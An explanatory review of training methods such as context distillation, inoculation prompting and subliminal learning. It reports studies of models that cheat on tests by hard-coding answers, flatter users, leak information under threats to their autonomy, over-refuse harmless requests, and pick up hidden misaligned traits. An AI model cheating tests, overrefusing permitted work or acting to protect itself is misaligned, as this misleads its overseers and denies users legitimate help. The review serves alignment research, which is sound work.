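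A model with a misalignment rate near zero on one test can also misbehave under other conditions. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful chats and insecure code. Training on insecure code is known to make models behave badly well beyond programming. On standard questions, even a model trained on 90 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time. When a system prompt asked for answers to the same questions in the form of a Python string, the rate was 25 percent. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's models have a similar problem, but later case studies from Anthropic found other failures in leading models, including altered records and a hidden code change.

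### What the student sees instead

After removing the clause, the developer can choose not to replace it, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their values prompts. This suits a model that people will run without the guidance. The developer keeps the rest of the system prompt because real requests often include one.

Another option is to leave a shorter instruction in place. Meta used a version of this, called Ghost Attention, for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, because they tended to stop following an instruction such as "always answer in haiku" after a few exchanges. Meta's researchers attached the instruction to every user message in a conversation and sampled replies. They then deleted it from every message except the first and trained the model only on the final reply, since earlier replies might not have followed the instruction. This taught the model to keep following an instruction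 given once at the start of a conversation, but did not train the haiku rule itself into the weights. Meta reported that the trained models kept following an instruction for more than 20 turns.

A developer can also train the student with a prompt that calls for the opposite of the response. Kutasov and colleagues wrote one that begins "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals" and placed it before well-behaved responses during training. They report that this lowered the misalignment rate by more, but give no figure.

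This could work because fine-tuning pushes harder on tokens to which the model gives a low probability. If the model gives the example's next token a probability p, the training step raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a well-behaved response opens with a word that the model would choose 90 percent of the time under a neutral prompt and 20 percent under the ruthless one. The push is proportional to 0.1 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The developer deletes the clause for the same reason. With the clause still in its input, the student would already give the response a high probability and would have little left to learn.

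A contrasting prompt may have a drawback, because a student that repeatedly sees good responses after a bad instruction could learn to disregard system prompts rather than to be good. For the records clause, a prompt such as "Give the buyer whatever they want to see" would be a safer contrast than "Ignore your instructions", because it concerns only the behaviour in question. The developer should still check afterwards that the model follows ordinary instructions.

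### Inoculation prompting and recontextualization

The same effect can keep unwanted behaviour out of a model. If the training data contains behaviour the developer doesn't want, training with a prompt that asks for that behaviour makes it less surprising, so the student learns less of it. Two groups found this independently in 2025, and both called it inoculation prompting.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed this effect in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and kept them on unrelated questions. The researchers then added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. When tested without that prompt, the new model answered in English but still often used capitals. A prompt about capitals had the reverse effect. The prompt about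 Spanish also made GPT-4.1 somewhat less likely to learn the capitals, so the separation wasn't perfect.

The effect of a prompt during training depends on its meaning. When Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, a prompt describing the flaws in the code prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the flaws did not. They also taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. A matching experiment with Alice, a character who writes in capitals, gave a weaker result.

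In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could still learn the useful part of flawed data. In one experiment, every training example was a program that passed the test shown in the problem by hard-coding the answer. They added an instruction to the training prompts, called an inoculation prompt, that asked for code that would work only on that test. When they removed the instruction after training, the model wrote more correct programs and cheated less than one trained on the same data with ordinary prompts. With the better inoculation prompts, it also outperformed the original model. The method also reduced toxicity in replies to Reddit posts, agreement with users' wrong answers in mathematics, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

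Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing a prompt by measuring how strongly each candidate brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. Across four settings, this measure correlated with how well the prompt worked (between 0.57 and 0.90), but it is only a rough guide. In the mathematics task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

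This could help when a specification pipeline produces responses with habits that nobody wrote into the specification. Suppose the rewritten answers about the dairy's log nearly always begin by praising the question. The developer could add "Start by praising the user" to the training prompts, so that the student learns to handle the records but picks up less flattery. Wichers and colleagues saw a similar effect in the mathematics task, where instructions to praise the user reduced praise after training. Most of those instructions did not stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers, so the prompt has to name the specific habit the developer wants to reduce.

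In recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then trains on them under a prompt that permits it (described in Africa and Holmes, 2026, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*). Azarbal and colleagues applied it in RL, where a flawed scoring procedure can reward cheating. For the dairy, the model would write its response with the records clause in view and train with a prompt saying that made-up readings are acceptable. The permissive prompt makes bad responses likely, so the student learns less from any that get past the filter. Good responses are less expected under that prompt, so they affect the student more.

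| Method | Prompt while the model writes | Prompt while the student trains | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the clause | Calls for good behaviour | Silent about it | Student absorbs the good behaviour |
| Ghost Attention | Instruction in every message | Instruction in the first message only | Student keeps following it |
| Contrasting prompt | Calls for good behaviour | Calls for bad behaviour | Student absorbs more of the good behaviour |
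| Inoculation | Any; the data already shows bad behaviour | Calls for bad behaviour | Student absorbs less of the bad behaviour |
| Recontextualization | Discourages bad behaviour | Permits bad behaviour | Good responses have more effect, bad ones less |

Results in RL are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated on nearly every problem when the prompt included a hint about passing the test, but almost never after the hint was removed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained with an inoculation prompt on coding tasks still cheated 23 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the system prompt at test time. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic nevertheless used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

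Unwanted behaviour can also return after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues found that the training prompt could bring it back, and so could harmless prompts of similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but still present when the training responses came from the model itself or included written reasoning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts are most likely to revive a behaviour when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it had during training. Similar wording predicts this less well, so a developer can't find all the risky prompts by searching for paraphrases.

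Africa and Holmes tried to prevent this by replacing the English prompt with a new token that users can't type. They taught the frozen model what the token meant, used it as the inoculation prompt, and removed it before deployment. In one test, they trained a Qwen model on reckless advice about extreme sports. After inoculation in English, typing the English prompt or a close variant produced misaligned answers 32 percent of the time. With the token, the rate was 0.1 percent. But the method failed for sycophancy and harassment, and in two of the three models tested, an attacker with access to the weights could still recover part of the bad behaviour.

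The same weakness could affect a specification trained in with a contrasting or permissive prompt. For example, a model that learned the records clause under "made-up readings are acceptable" could show the weakness if a company put a similar sentence in its system prompt. The developer should test the finished model with that sentence, with similar ones, and with no prompt.

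## Filtering the data and finding unintended patterns

The judge model at the end of the pipeline reads one response at a time, so it can reject a response only for faults within that response. Suppose 8,000 responses about incomplete records each sensibly tell the user to call the people who rely on the record. The judge passes them all, and the student model may then learn to recommend a phone call to someone who only wants to sort a spreadsheet. A developer has to look at the dataset as a whole to catch this kind of pattern before training.

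### Training traits into Gemini

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind ran into this problem in 2026 while training Gemini 3 Flash to have a set of good traits. They started from a traits document, a short bulleted list, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the training data.

The researchers followed much the same steps as Kutasov and colleagues, including the rewrite and the removal of the system prompt before training. They instructed Pro to show each trait without exaggerating it or mentioning the document, and in a further step they removed prompts that were too similar. They then trained Flash on the resulting conversations.

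These conversations had only one exchange each, and in all of them a user wanted advice on a difficult problem. The researchers therefore chose four tests that were out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data:

- Flash plays a therapist, and another model plays a client who tries over several turns to get the therapist to confirm a delusion.
- Flash has tools, a task and a strong incentive to break a rule in order to perform well.
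- Flash reads emails in an invented workplace and faces a threat to its autonomy or a conflict with its goal, as in Anthropic's honeypots. The test measures whether it does things such as leaking information.
- An auditor model receives one trait and has five turns to make Flash violate it. Before each turn, the auditor decides whether to push harder, ease off or try something else.

Training on the conversations improved results on all four tests, by amounts Google DeepMind describes as mild to significant. Training on documents that portray Gemini as having the traits improved results on most of the tests, and the gains from the two kinds of training often added together. Scores for general chat and coding hardly changed. The researchers used the five-turn audit to tune their method, so the other three tests are better evidence that the traits carried over to new situations.

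They also tried training on pairs of responses, one written with the trait in the prompt and one without. The standard method for pairs, direct preference optimization, mostly made the rejected responses extremely unlikely instead of making the preferred ones more likely. A modified version sometimes did slightly better than SFT but was harder to keep stable, and the researchers concluded it wasn't worth using.

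For an early dataset meant to teach "appropriate agency", the researchers generated examples in which the model asked for clarification when a question was underspecified. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?".

### Counting patterns before training

The researchers then built a procedure to run on every new dataset. A language model reads several batches of conversations and lists the features of structure, rhetoric or behaviour that recur in each. The procedure then merges duplicates and drops any feature listed for only one batch. It turns each remaining feature into a question for a judge model, which counts how often the feature occurs in a larger sample, including both loose and unmistakable matches. For the records clause, the count might show that 94 percent of responses tell the user to contact somebody,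 and the developer would still have to decide whether that is too many.

Google DeepMind used the procedure when a model did worse than expected on the delusion test, and found that a large share of the training responses opened by validating the user's feelings. This looked like the cause, since a therapist who begins that way could easily end up accepting the delusion. To check, the researchers removed those responses and retrained the model. In a separate run, they removed responses whose first sentence directly agreed with the user's premise or refuted it. Each pattern had appeared in more than 20 percent of the data.

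After the researchers removed the examples that showed each habit and retrained the model, validating openings fell from 26 to 20 percent of responses, and direct openings fell from 52 to 41 percent. Each habit shrank by only about a fifth, and the rest presumably came from Flash's other training or from examples that the judge had missed. The delusion scores stayed about the same, so the obvious explanation for the poor score was probably wrong, which only retraining revealed. Both retrained models and the one trained on the full dataset scored much better than a model without the synthetic data.

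Counting words is sometimes enough to find an unintended pattern. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select in ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. During RL, the scoring procedure for this personality had favoured answers that mentioned creatures.

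The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so someone has to read what a word filter catches. The company removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction about goblins to the prompt of its coding agent, Codex. A specification pipeline can produce the same kind of feedback loop, because it also trains models on text that models wrote.

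Simply showing a dataset to a strong model and asking what will go wrong did not work reliably in two 2026 studies. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested this with over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a failure such as deception or sycophancy. On a set in which half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0 percent, no better than chance. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) likewise reports that neither leading models nor human annotators could reliably spot such problems in advance.

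Chen and colleagues reached 69.7 percent by dividing the task into steps. An auditor model searched the dataset and wrote a report, and a second reading scored how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combined these scores with how often each failure had appeared after other training runs and how often the target model already showed it. Removing the examples this system flagged in UltraChat, a public chat dataset, usually improved models on multiple-choice tests but made little difference in open-ended conversations. The researchers had also planted the misbehaviour in their flawed datasets, and it might be easier to recognise as a problem than a surplus of sensible clarifying questions.

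### From "if X then Y" to "always Y"

Google DeepMind explains the clarification habit by describing two rules that a model could learn from the same data. The developer wants the model to learn "if X then Y", where X is a situation that calls for trait Y, but it can learn "always do Y" from a dataset made up mostly of such cases.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that Y appears in a response exactly when X holds, and that X holds in a fraction q of the training examples. A model that has learned the condition can predict perfectly whether Y will appear. A model that ignores X can do no better than give Y the probability q every time, and its average extra loss is

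H(q) = − q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

If X holds in half the examples, the extra loss is 0.69, so training strongly favours learning the condition. At 95 percent the extra loss is 0.20, and at 100 percent it is zero. Training on a dataset in which every question needs clarifying therefore puts no pressure on a model to learn when clarification is unnecessary. For the records clause, the developer should add conversations about complete records, in which the best response is just to do the sum or sort the column.

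In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy on data for Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is all public. About 250 of its training examples ask when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrects the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. These false denials became less common when the researchers trained models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that confirmed true inventions. Every version still rejected more than 90 percent of the false claims, so the remedy did little harm to the behaviour the developers wanted.

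Those 250 examples were less than 0.03 percent of Tülu 3's data, so a search for patterns that appear in over 20 percent of responses would have missed them. They did harm because they made up so much of the data for one type of question. A developer should also count patterns within groups of similar prompts.

Murray and colleagues built a tool that does something similar, starting from a bad response. It finds the most similar training responses and counts the features their prompts share. In one case, Tülu 3 had answered a question with code nobody asked for, and the tool traced this to formal vocabulary in the prompt. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

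A fuller traits document may also help. The one that worked best for Google DeepMind explained how to weigh traits against each other and when not to follow them. The researchers suspect that generating data from a bare list of traits forces them into conversations where they don't belong, though they didn't test this separately.

### Mixing in ordinary data

Even a good traits document leaves out most of what people ask a model to do. If every synthetic conversation is designed to show good character, none will be a plain request to convert a file or translate a menu. Google DeepMind therefore mixed its synthetic conversations into the ordinary SFT data for Flash. This worked much better than fine-tuning on synthetic data alone after ordinary training, which was more likely to produce strange behaviour. Kujanpää and colleagues had seen a similar benefit from mixing unrelated instructions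 into training on facts.

The synthetic conversations contained no tool calls, and some models trained without the ordinary data became worse at using tools. This also made the safety tests harder to interpret. In the test with an incentive to break a rule, a model that can no longer call a tool correctly may make up a reason for not calling it, which can look like a principled refusal. A developer should check that the model can still do the task before counting a refusal as good behavior.

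Mixing in ordinary data doesn't remove every unintended pattern. Tülu 3's dataset had about 940,000 examples, most of them unrelated to inventions, and the model still learned to deny that Franklin invented the lightning rod. Ordinary data preserves abilities such as tool use, but removing a narrow pattern requires counterexamples that resemble the prompts that trigger it.

### The safety prompt in Llama 2

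Meta had run into the problem of overapplied guidance in 2023, when it used context distillation to make its Llama 2 chat models safer. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the researchers distilled short safety prompts, generated from templates with adjectives such as "responsible" and "wise". For some requests, they used a longer prompt that outlined how to answer that type of risk. For misinformation, the outline was to refute the false claim, give evidence and point to further reading. These tailored prompts raised safety scores more than the general ones did.

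Meta found that distilling the safety prompt on ordinary requests made the model worse and led it to refuse more of them. It therefore used the method only on adversarial requests, which try to draw out unsafe responses. Even on those requests, the prompt could make a good response worse, because the model overemphasised safety and gave vague answers full of general concerns. Meta therefore scored the responses generated with and without the prompt using a safety reward model, which is trained to rate how safe a response is. It kept the response generated with the prompt only if that response scored higher than the original.

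This check helped most where the original responses were bad. But it compared only safety scores, so a vague answer could replace a useful one if it seemed slightly safer. A developer whose specification has several aims would want the new response to be better overall.

*Llama 2* also shows that a test can easily miss false refusals. As the researchers added more safety data of all kinds, the model refused more legitimate requests. With all the safety data included, it still refused only about 0.05 percent of ordinary requests. It refused a much larger share of 210 harmless requests that the researchers had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as one for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

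### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A careful reader could have found all the patterns described so far, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can also acquire a trait from data in which no reader would see it. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment, in which a teacher model prompted to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a student model on the rest, and the student developed the same preference. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or chains of thought, and it can pass on misaligned behaviour too.

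The steps are the same as in a specification pipeline. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that this is context distillation on questions unrelated to the prompt.

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical account for models that start from the same weights. In simplified form, let d be a small difference between the weights of a fine-tuned teacher and those of the student. Let J be the matrix that describes how the student's outputs on the training questions change as its weights change. The outputs of the two models then differ by about Jd. A small training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. The dot product of this movement with d is

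d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

This is never negative, so a training step towards the teacher's numbers never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, and usually moves them slightly closer. The student therefore picks up the teacher's preference for owls while learning to produce its numbers.

A prompted teacher can have the same weights as the student, so transfer from it needs a different explanation. Blank and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they cancelled this direction in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all the effect disappeared. Prompts whose effects a single direction couldn't imitate did not influence the student. A general leaning may therefore transfer this way more easily than a detailed rule with exceptions.

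Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it grew and then shrank as they increased the size of the adapter, and that it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen model, trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers about favourite animals when given the same system prompt as in training. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9 percent, not far above the original model's 8.9 percent.

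In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M, and found that it can also pass between models with different starting weights, though far more weakly. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 percent of training runs gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control run did, and the median increase in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the teacher and student had different starting weights and saw their training data in different orders, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 points.

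In the Pythia models, much of the signal came from how often each number occurred. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn in the same proportions, 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained. In the OLMo models, only 5 to 36 percent remained. Like the clarifying questions, these frequencies are a property of the whole dataset, but a developer counting patterns would have no reason to suspect them.

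### Filtering when teacher and student are the same model

Subliminal learning is usually strongest when a developer generates training data with the student's own model. A filter can still remove bad responses, but the student may acquire a trait that doesn't appear in the text. If the teacher and student have identical weights, any flaw in those weights is already in the student, and only the teacher's prompt can add a new one. The risk is greater if the teacher has been trained further, such as in an RL run where it learned to cheat.

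The developer should therefore examine the teacher and its prompt as well as the responses. Suppose the system prompt for the dairy conversations also described the assistant as an eager salesman for the company. The student might still learn this salesmanship even if the developer deleted every response that recommends a product. It would be safer to delete that line from the prompt before generating the responses.

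Another approach is to remove the signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier research that traced the effect to a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the loss removed most of the effect. But in context distillation, the student learns the guidance from the tokens where the prompt changes the teacher's choice, so a developer can't simply leave them all out.

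Hu and colleagues instead try to recover the hidden prompt from the dataset. They keep the model's weights fixed and train a set of vectors, used in place of a system prompt, to make the dataset as probable as possible. They then have the model describe those vectors in words, and search for the wording that best fits the data. On number sequences from teachers prompted to prefer cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. The method also identified the animal from some datasets that had no effect on a student in ordinary training. A developer could run it on filtered data and check the recovered prompt for anything that isn't in the specification. However, a long specification would be much harder to recover than a prompt about a favorite animal.

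Tests after training should also cover related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a trait similar to the teacher's more strongly than the teacher's trait itself. Some of Nief and colleagues' wolf students named the wolverine as their favourite animal.

Using an unrelated model as the teacher gives less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. Tang and colleagues had students write continuations of ordinary documents, screened out any that mentioned the teacher's preferred animal, and trained the students to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The word "bear" was absent from the text, but the teacher still gave it a probability at every position, and the student learned from that. In a related experiment,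 removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the effect. A developer who trains on probabilities therefore has to consider those given to words absent from the text, as well as the filtered text itself.

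## Choosing the training loss

After filtering the dataset, a developer still has to choose a loss. The three common losses train the student to predict text that the prompted teacher wrote, to match the teacher's probabilities on that text, or to match the teacher's probabilities on replies the student generates itself. They need different data and computing, and they produce different students whenever the student cannot match the teacher perfectly.

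### Three formulas

Let x be the user's request, C the guiding text and y a reply. At each position t in the reply, q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v given C, x and the reply so far, and p(v) is the student's probability for the same token given only x and the reply so far.

SFT uses the loss given earlier for the rewritten responses, which depends only on the tokens in the teacher's reply:

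SFT loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ)

Forward KL, the direction Askell and colleagues used, puts the teacher first:

Forward KL = Σₜ Σᵥ q(v) · log( q(v) / p(v) )

Reverse KL puts the student first, and developers usually apply it to replies that the student has written:

Reverse KL = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

SFT is a noisy version of forward KL. Song and Zheng (2026) state in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the SFT loss, averaged over the teacher's possible next tokens, equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the teacher's distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. The student can't change that entropy, so with unlimited samples the two losses would favour the same student.

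SFT needs only the text of the teacher's replies, so the developer can use a teacher through an API, and the replies can be rewritten before training. Forward KL needs the teacher's probabilities at each position, and a model like Qwen3 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. For 10,000 replies of 800 tokens each, storing every probability in two bytes would take about 2.4 terabytes. Keeping only the 50 most likely tokens and grouping the rest into one category, as Askell and colleagues did, reduces this to about 2.4 gigabytes.

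Developers can't store the targets for the student's own replies in advance, because the replies change as the student learns. The student has to generate text throughout training, and the teacher has to stay available to score it. If the student is an adapter on a frozen model, one copy of that model can serve as both, with the adapter switched off for the teacher. Some developers save memory by comparing the two models' probabilities only for the token the student picked. Training makes that token more likely if the teacher's probability, q, is larger than the student's, p, and less likely if it is smaller. Song and Zheng point out that making a bad token less likely doesn't show the student what to write instead.

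| Loss | Text | Needed from the teacher | Work during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher's replies, possibly rewritten | The text | Train the student |
| Forward KL | Usually the teacher's replies | Probabilities for many tokens at each position, which can be stored | Train the student |
| Reverse KL | Usually the student's replies | Probabilities for replies that are new at every step | Generate, score with the teacher, train the student |

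### Three possible replies

In a simplified version of the dairy example, the supervisor asks what to write in the gap in the temperature log, and a model has only three possible replies, each treated as a single token. It can leave the gap blank and explain it, tell the supervisor to call the buyer first, or invent three readings. The teacher has the records clause in its prompt, and two imperfect students do not.

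| | Leave the gap and explain | Call the buyer first | Invent readings | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Student B | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for student A, which gives both good replies but invents readings a third of the time. Reverse KL is lower for student B, which invents readings no more often than the teacher but almost never suggests the call.

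The difference arises because forward KL weights each reply by the teacher's probability and reverse KL weights it by the student's. Under forward KL, the invented readings have a weight of only 0.02, so student A's fault raises its loss only by taking probability away from the good replies. Student B's missing phone call has a weight of 0.49 and adds 1.57 to the sum. Under reverse KL, student A's invented readings add 0.93, while student B's missing phone call has a weight of 0.02 and hardly affects the total.

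For a prohibition such as "never help make up entries", student B is clearly better. But many rules require a model to choose between several good replies, or to present several political views fairly. A student that always gives the same acceptable reply can break such a rule without writing anything to which the teacher assigns a low probability, and forward KL penalises that student heavily.

The direction matters most when the student is too small to match the teacher or when training stops early. It also affects how fast the student improves. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive how hard each loss pushes on a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities:

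Forward KL: p(v) − q(v)

Reverse KL: p(v) · [ log( p(v) / q(v) ) − reverse KL ]

A negative value means that training raises the score. The values for student B's phone call are −0.47 with forward KL and −0.08 with reverse KL. If the student gave the call a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.02, the values would be −0.49 and about −0.0009. Reverse KL therefore barely teaches a reply that the student almost never gives. It is better than forward KL at removing a reply that the student already gives. For student A's invented readings, the value is 0.70 with reverse KL and 0.31 with forward KL, so reverse KL lowers the score more strongly.

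The students also differ in how varied their replies are. The teacher's entropy is 0.78, while student A's is 1.10 and student B's is 0.20. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) explains that reverse KL usually makes a student less varied than its teacher. In theory, the student can become more varied when the teacher's distribution is very flat, but the language-model experiments showed no such increase on average.

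### A general recipe from 2022

Early researchers paid more attention to what the teacher and student should have in their inputs than to the direction of the KL. Askell and colleagues had distilled one fixed prompt. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned this into a general method in which the developer supplies four things:

- A source of raw inputs, such as messages from people who keep records. A model can write these.
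- A teacher template, which wraps each input in the guidance, explanations and examples.
- A student template, which wraps the same input in whatever the student will have at run time. This may be a short instruction or nothing.
- An answer extractor, which selects the part of the teacher's output that the student should learn. It might delete the teacher's working and keep the final answer.

In these terms, the 2021 method used an empty student template and an extractor that kept everything. Snell and colleagues had the teacher generate text and trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities. To save memory, they approximated each distribution by drawing 100 tokens from it.

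They first tested the method on written instructions for ten language tasks, using an 11-billion-parameter model. The teacher's prompt contained a task description with two good and two bad examples, while the student received only the raw input. On a score that measures overlap with reference answers, the student rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. The student thus gained about three quarters of the benefit of the instructions while processing 11.1 times fewer tokens at run time. Before training, the student scored low because it had no way to know which task to do, so the gain is larger than it would be for most specifications.

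In a related test, the researchers distilled only the explanations of why the example answers were right or wrong. Across the ten tasks, the student improved more where the explanations had helped the teacher more (correlation 0.75). A developer should therefore check that a clause changes the prompted model's behaviour before distilling it.

Distillation also did better than ordinary training on the same examples. The researchers put eight examples of questions turned into database queries in the prompt of a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model, which then got 28.2 percent of new queries right. A distilled student got 27.9 percent without the examples in its prompt, and a model fine-tuned directly on the eight examples got 18.9 percent. Askell and colleagues had predicted a gap like this when they argued against fine-tuning on the text of a prompt.

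Snell and colleagues used the answer extractor to distill the result of written reasoning. A small model learned from 500 worked examples to add numbers of up to eight digits by writing out each step. They then trained a student on its final answers alone. The student's accuracy without writing out the steps rose from 0 to 94.7 percent, slightly above the teacher's 93 percent. Two other ways of training on the same worked examples reached 72 and 61 percent. The 11-billion-parameter model learned much less. Its accuracy rose from 1 to 17 percent on direct addition and from 17 to 30 percent on simple addition word problems.

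### Training on the student's own replies

All these students learned from text the teacher wrote, but at run time a student has to continue from its own words, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. If a student begins a reply with "At 1 a.m. it was 3 degrees", the training data has no example of how to continue, because the prompted teacher never began that way.

Small errors can add up over a long reply. Suppose the student has a 0.1 percent chance at each token of making a mistake it never recovers from. In a reply of 500 tokens, an average of more than 100 tokens will come at or after the mistake. If the student recovered from each mistake at once, the average would be half a token. Song and Zheng trace the remedy to earlier research on imitation, in which the learner acts and an expert then shows what to do in the situations the learner has reached.

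Ye and colleagues apply this to prompts. Each training step has four parts:

1. The student receives a batch of 128 questions without the prompt and writes a reply to each, up to 512 tokens long.
2. The teacher receives the prompt, the question and the student's reply. It writes nothing itself but gives its probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. The software computes the reverse KL at each position over the student's 256 likeliest tokens, and averages the results over the reply.
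4. Training updates the student's weights, and the student writes the next batch with the new weights.

The researchers ran 50 such steps, or 6,400 replies in all. The teacher was the original model with its weights frozen.

They tested two prompts that another group had optimised. The medical prompt asks for accurate, well-structured answers with a rationale, and its test was 500 multiple-choice medical questions. The safety prompt gives five guidelines for judging a statement's factual accuracy, emotional tone and other qualities, and its test was 500 questions on whether a text is offensive or hateful. The off-policy students trained on the prompted teacher's replies with forward KL.

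| Model and prompt | No prompt | Prompted | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

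On-policy training did best in five of the six rows. However, the scores count correct answers and don't measure whether the replies followed the prompt. The safety prompt also asks for a balanced account of different views, which the scores don't cover.

Ye and colleagues checked for side effects with IF-Eval, a test of following precise instructions. They ran it on models that had learned mathematics or simple games from notes, but not on the medical and safety students. A small Qwen model scored 67.3 before it learned a game about crossing a frozen lake, 65.1 after off-policy training and 67.1 after on-policy training. Off-policy training barely lowered the score of a larger model that had learned from notes on mathematics, which went from 81.3 to 81.2, compared with 81.7 after on-policy training. In a separate experiment, they distilled the safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen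 model into a 3-billion-parameter one and tested the student on the medical questions. The on-policy student kept roughly its original score and was about 4 points ahead of the off-policy one.

Freezing the teacher raised accuracy from 18.8 to 53.9 percent on the puzzle game Sokoban, and from 50.0 to 56.8 percent for the medical prompt on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The unfrozen teacher shared the student's weights as they changed throughout training, so an error in the student changed the teacher too, and some of these runs became steadily worse. Using a slow-moving average of the student's weights as the teacher reduces the problem.

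### Students that beat the prompted teacher

Every distilled student in the table scored higher than the prompted model it was trained to imitate, although a student that only copied its teacher should at best match it. Llama-3.2-3B answered 66.4 percent of the medical questions correctly with the prompt, 71.0 percent after off-policy training and 76.3 percent after on-policy training.

Ye and colleagues give one reason that the student in their mathematics and game experiments can outscore the prompted model, which is that it trains on extra problems the original model never had. The medical and safety students also trained on thousands of questions like those in the test. They had no answer key, but this training can still make a model more consistent. Suppose the prompted model picks the right answer to a medical question 60 percent of the time. A student that learns to give the same answer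 95 percent of the time will score higher without having learned any medicine.

*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) supports this explanation for on-policy training. Its experiments reproduced much of the usual gain without a teacher, by further lowering the probability of tokens that were already unlikely under the student. However, the off-policy students also beat the prompted model, by 1.9 to 13.8 points, and forward KL does not generally make a student more decisive, so some of the gain must have another source.

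Part of the student's lead over the prompted model may come from how the researchers picked the scores. They saved the student every two steps and reported the average of the three versions that did best on the test itself. The prompted model's score didn't benefit from this selection. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so choosing the best of 25 versions could easily add a point or two, but not the 10 points that separate 66.4 from 76.3.

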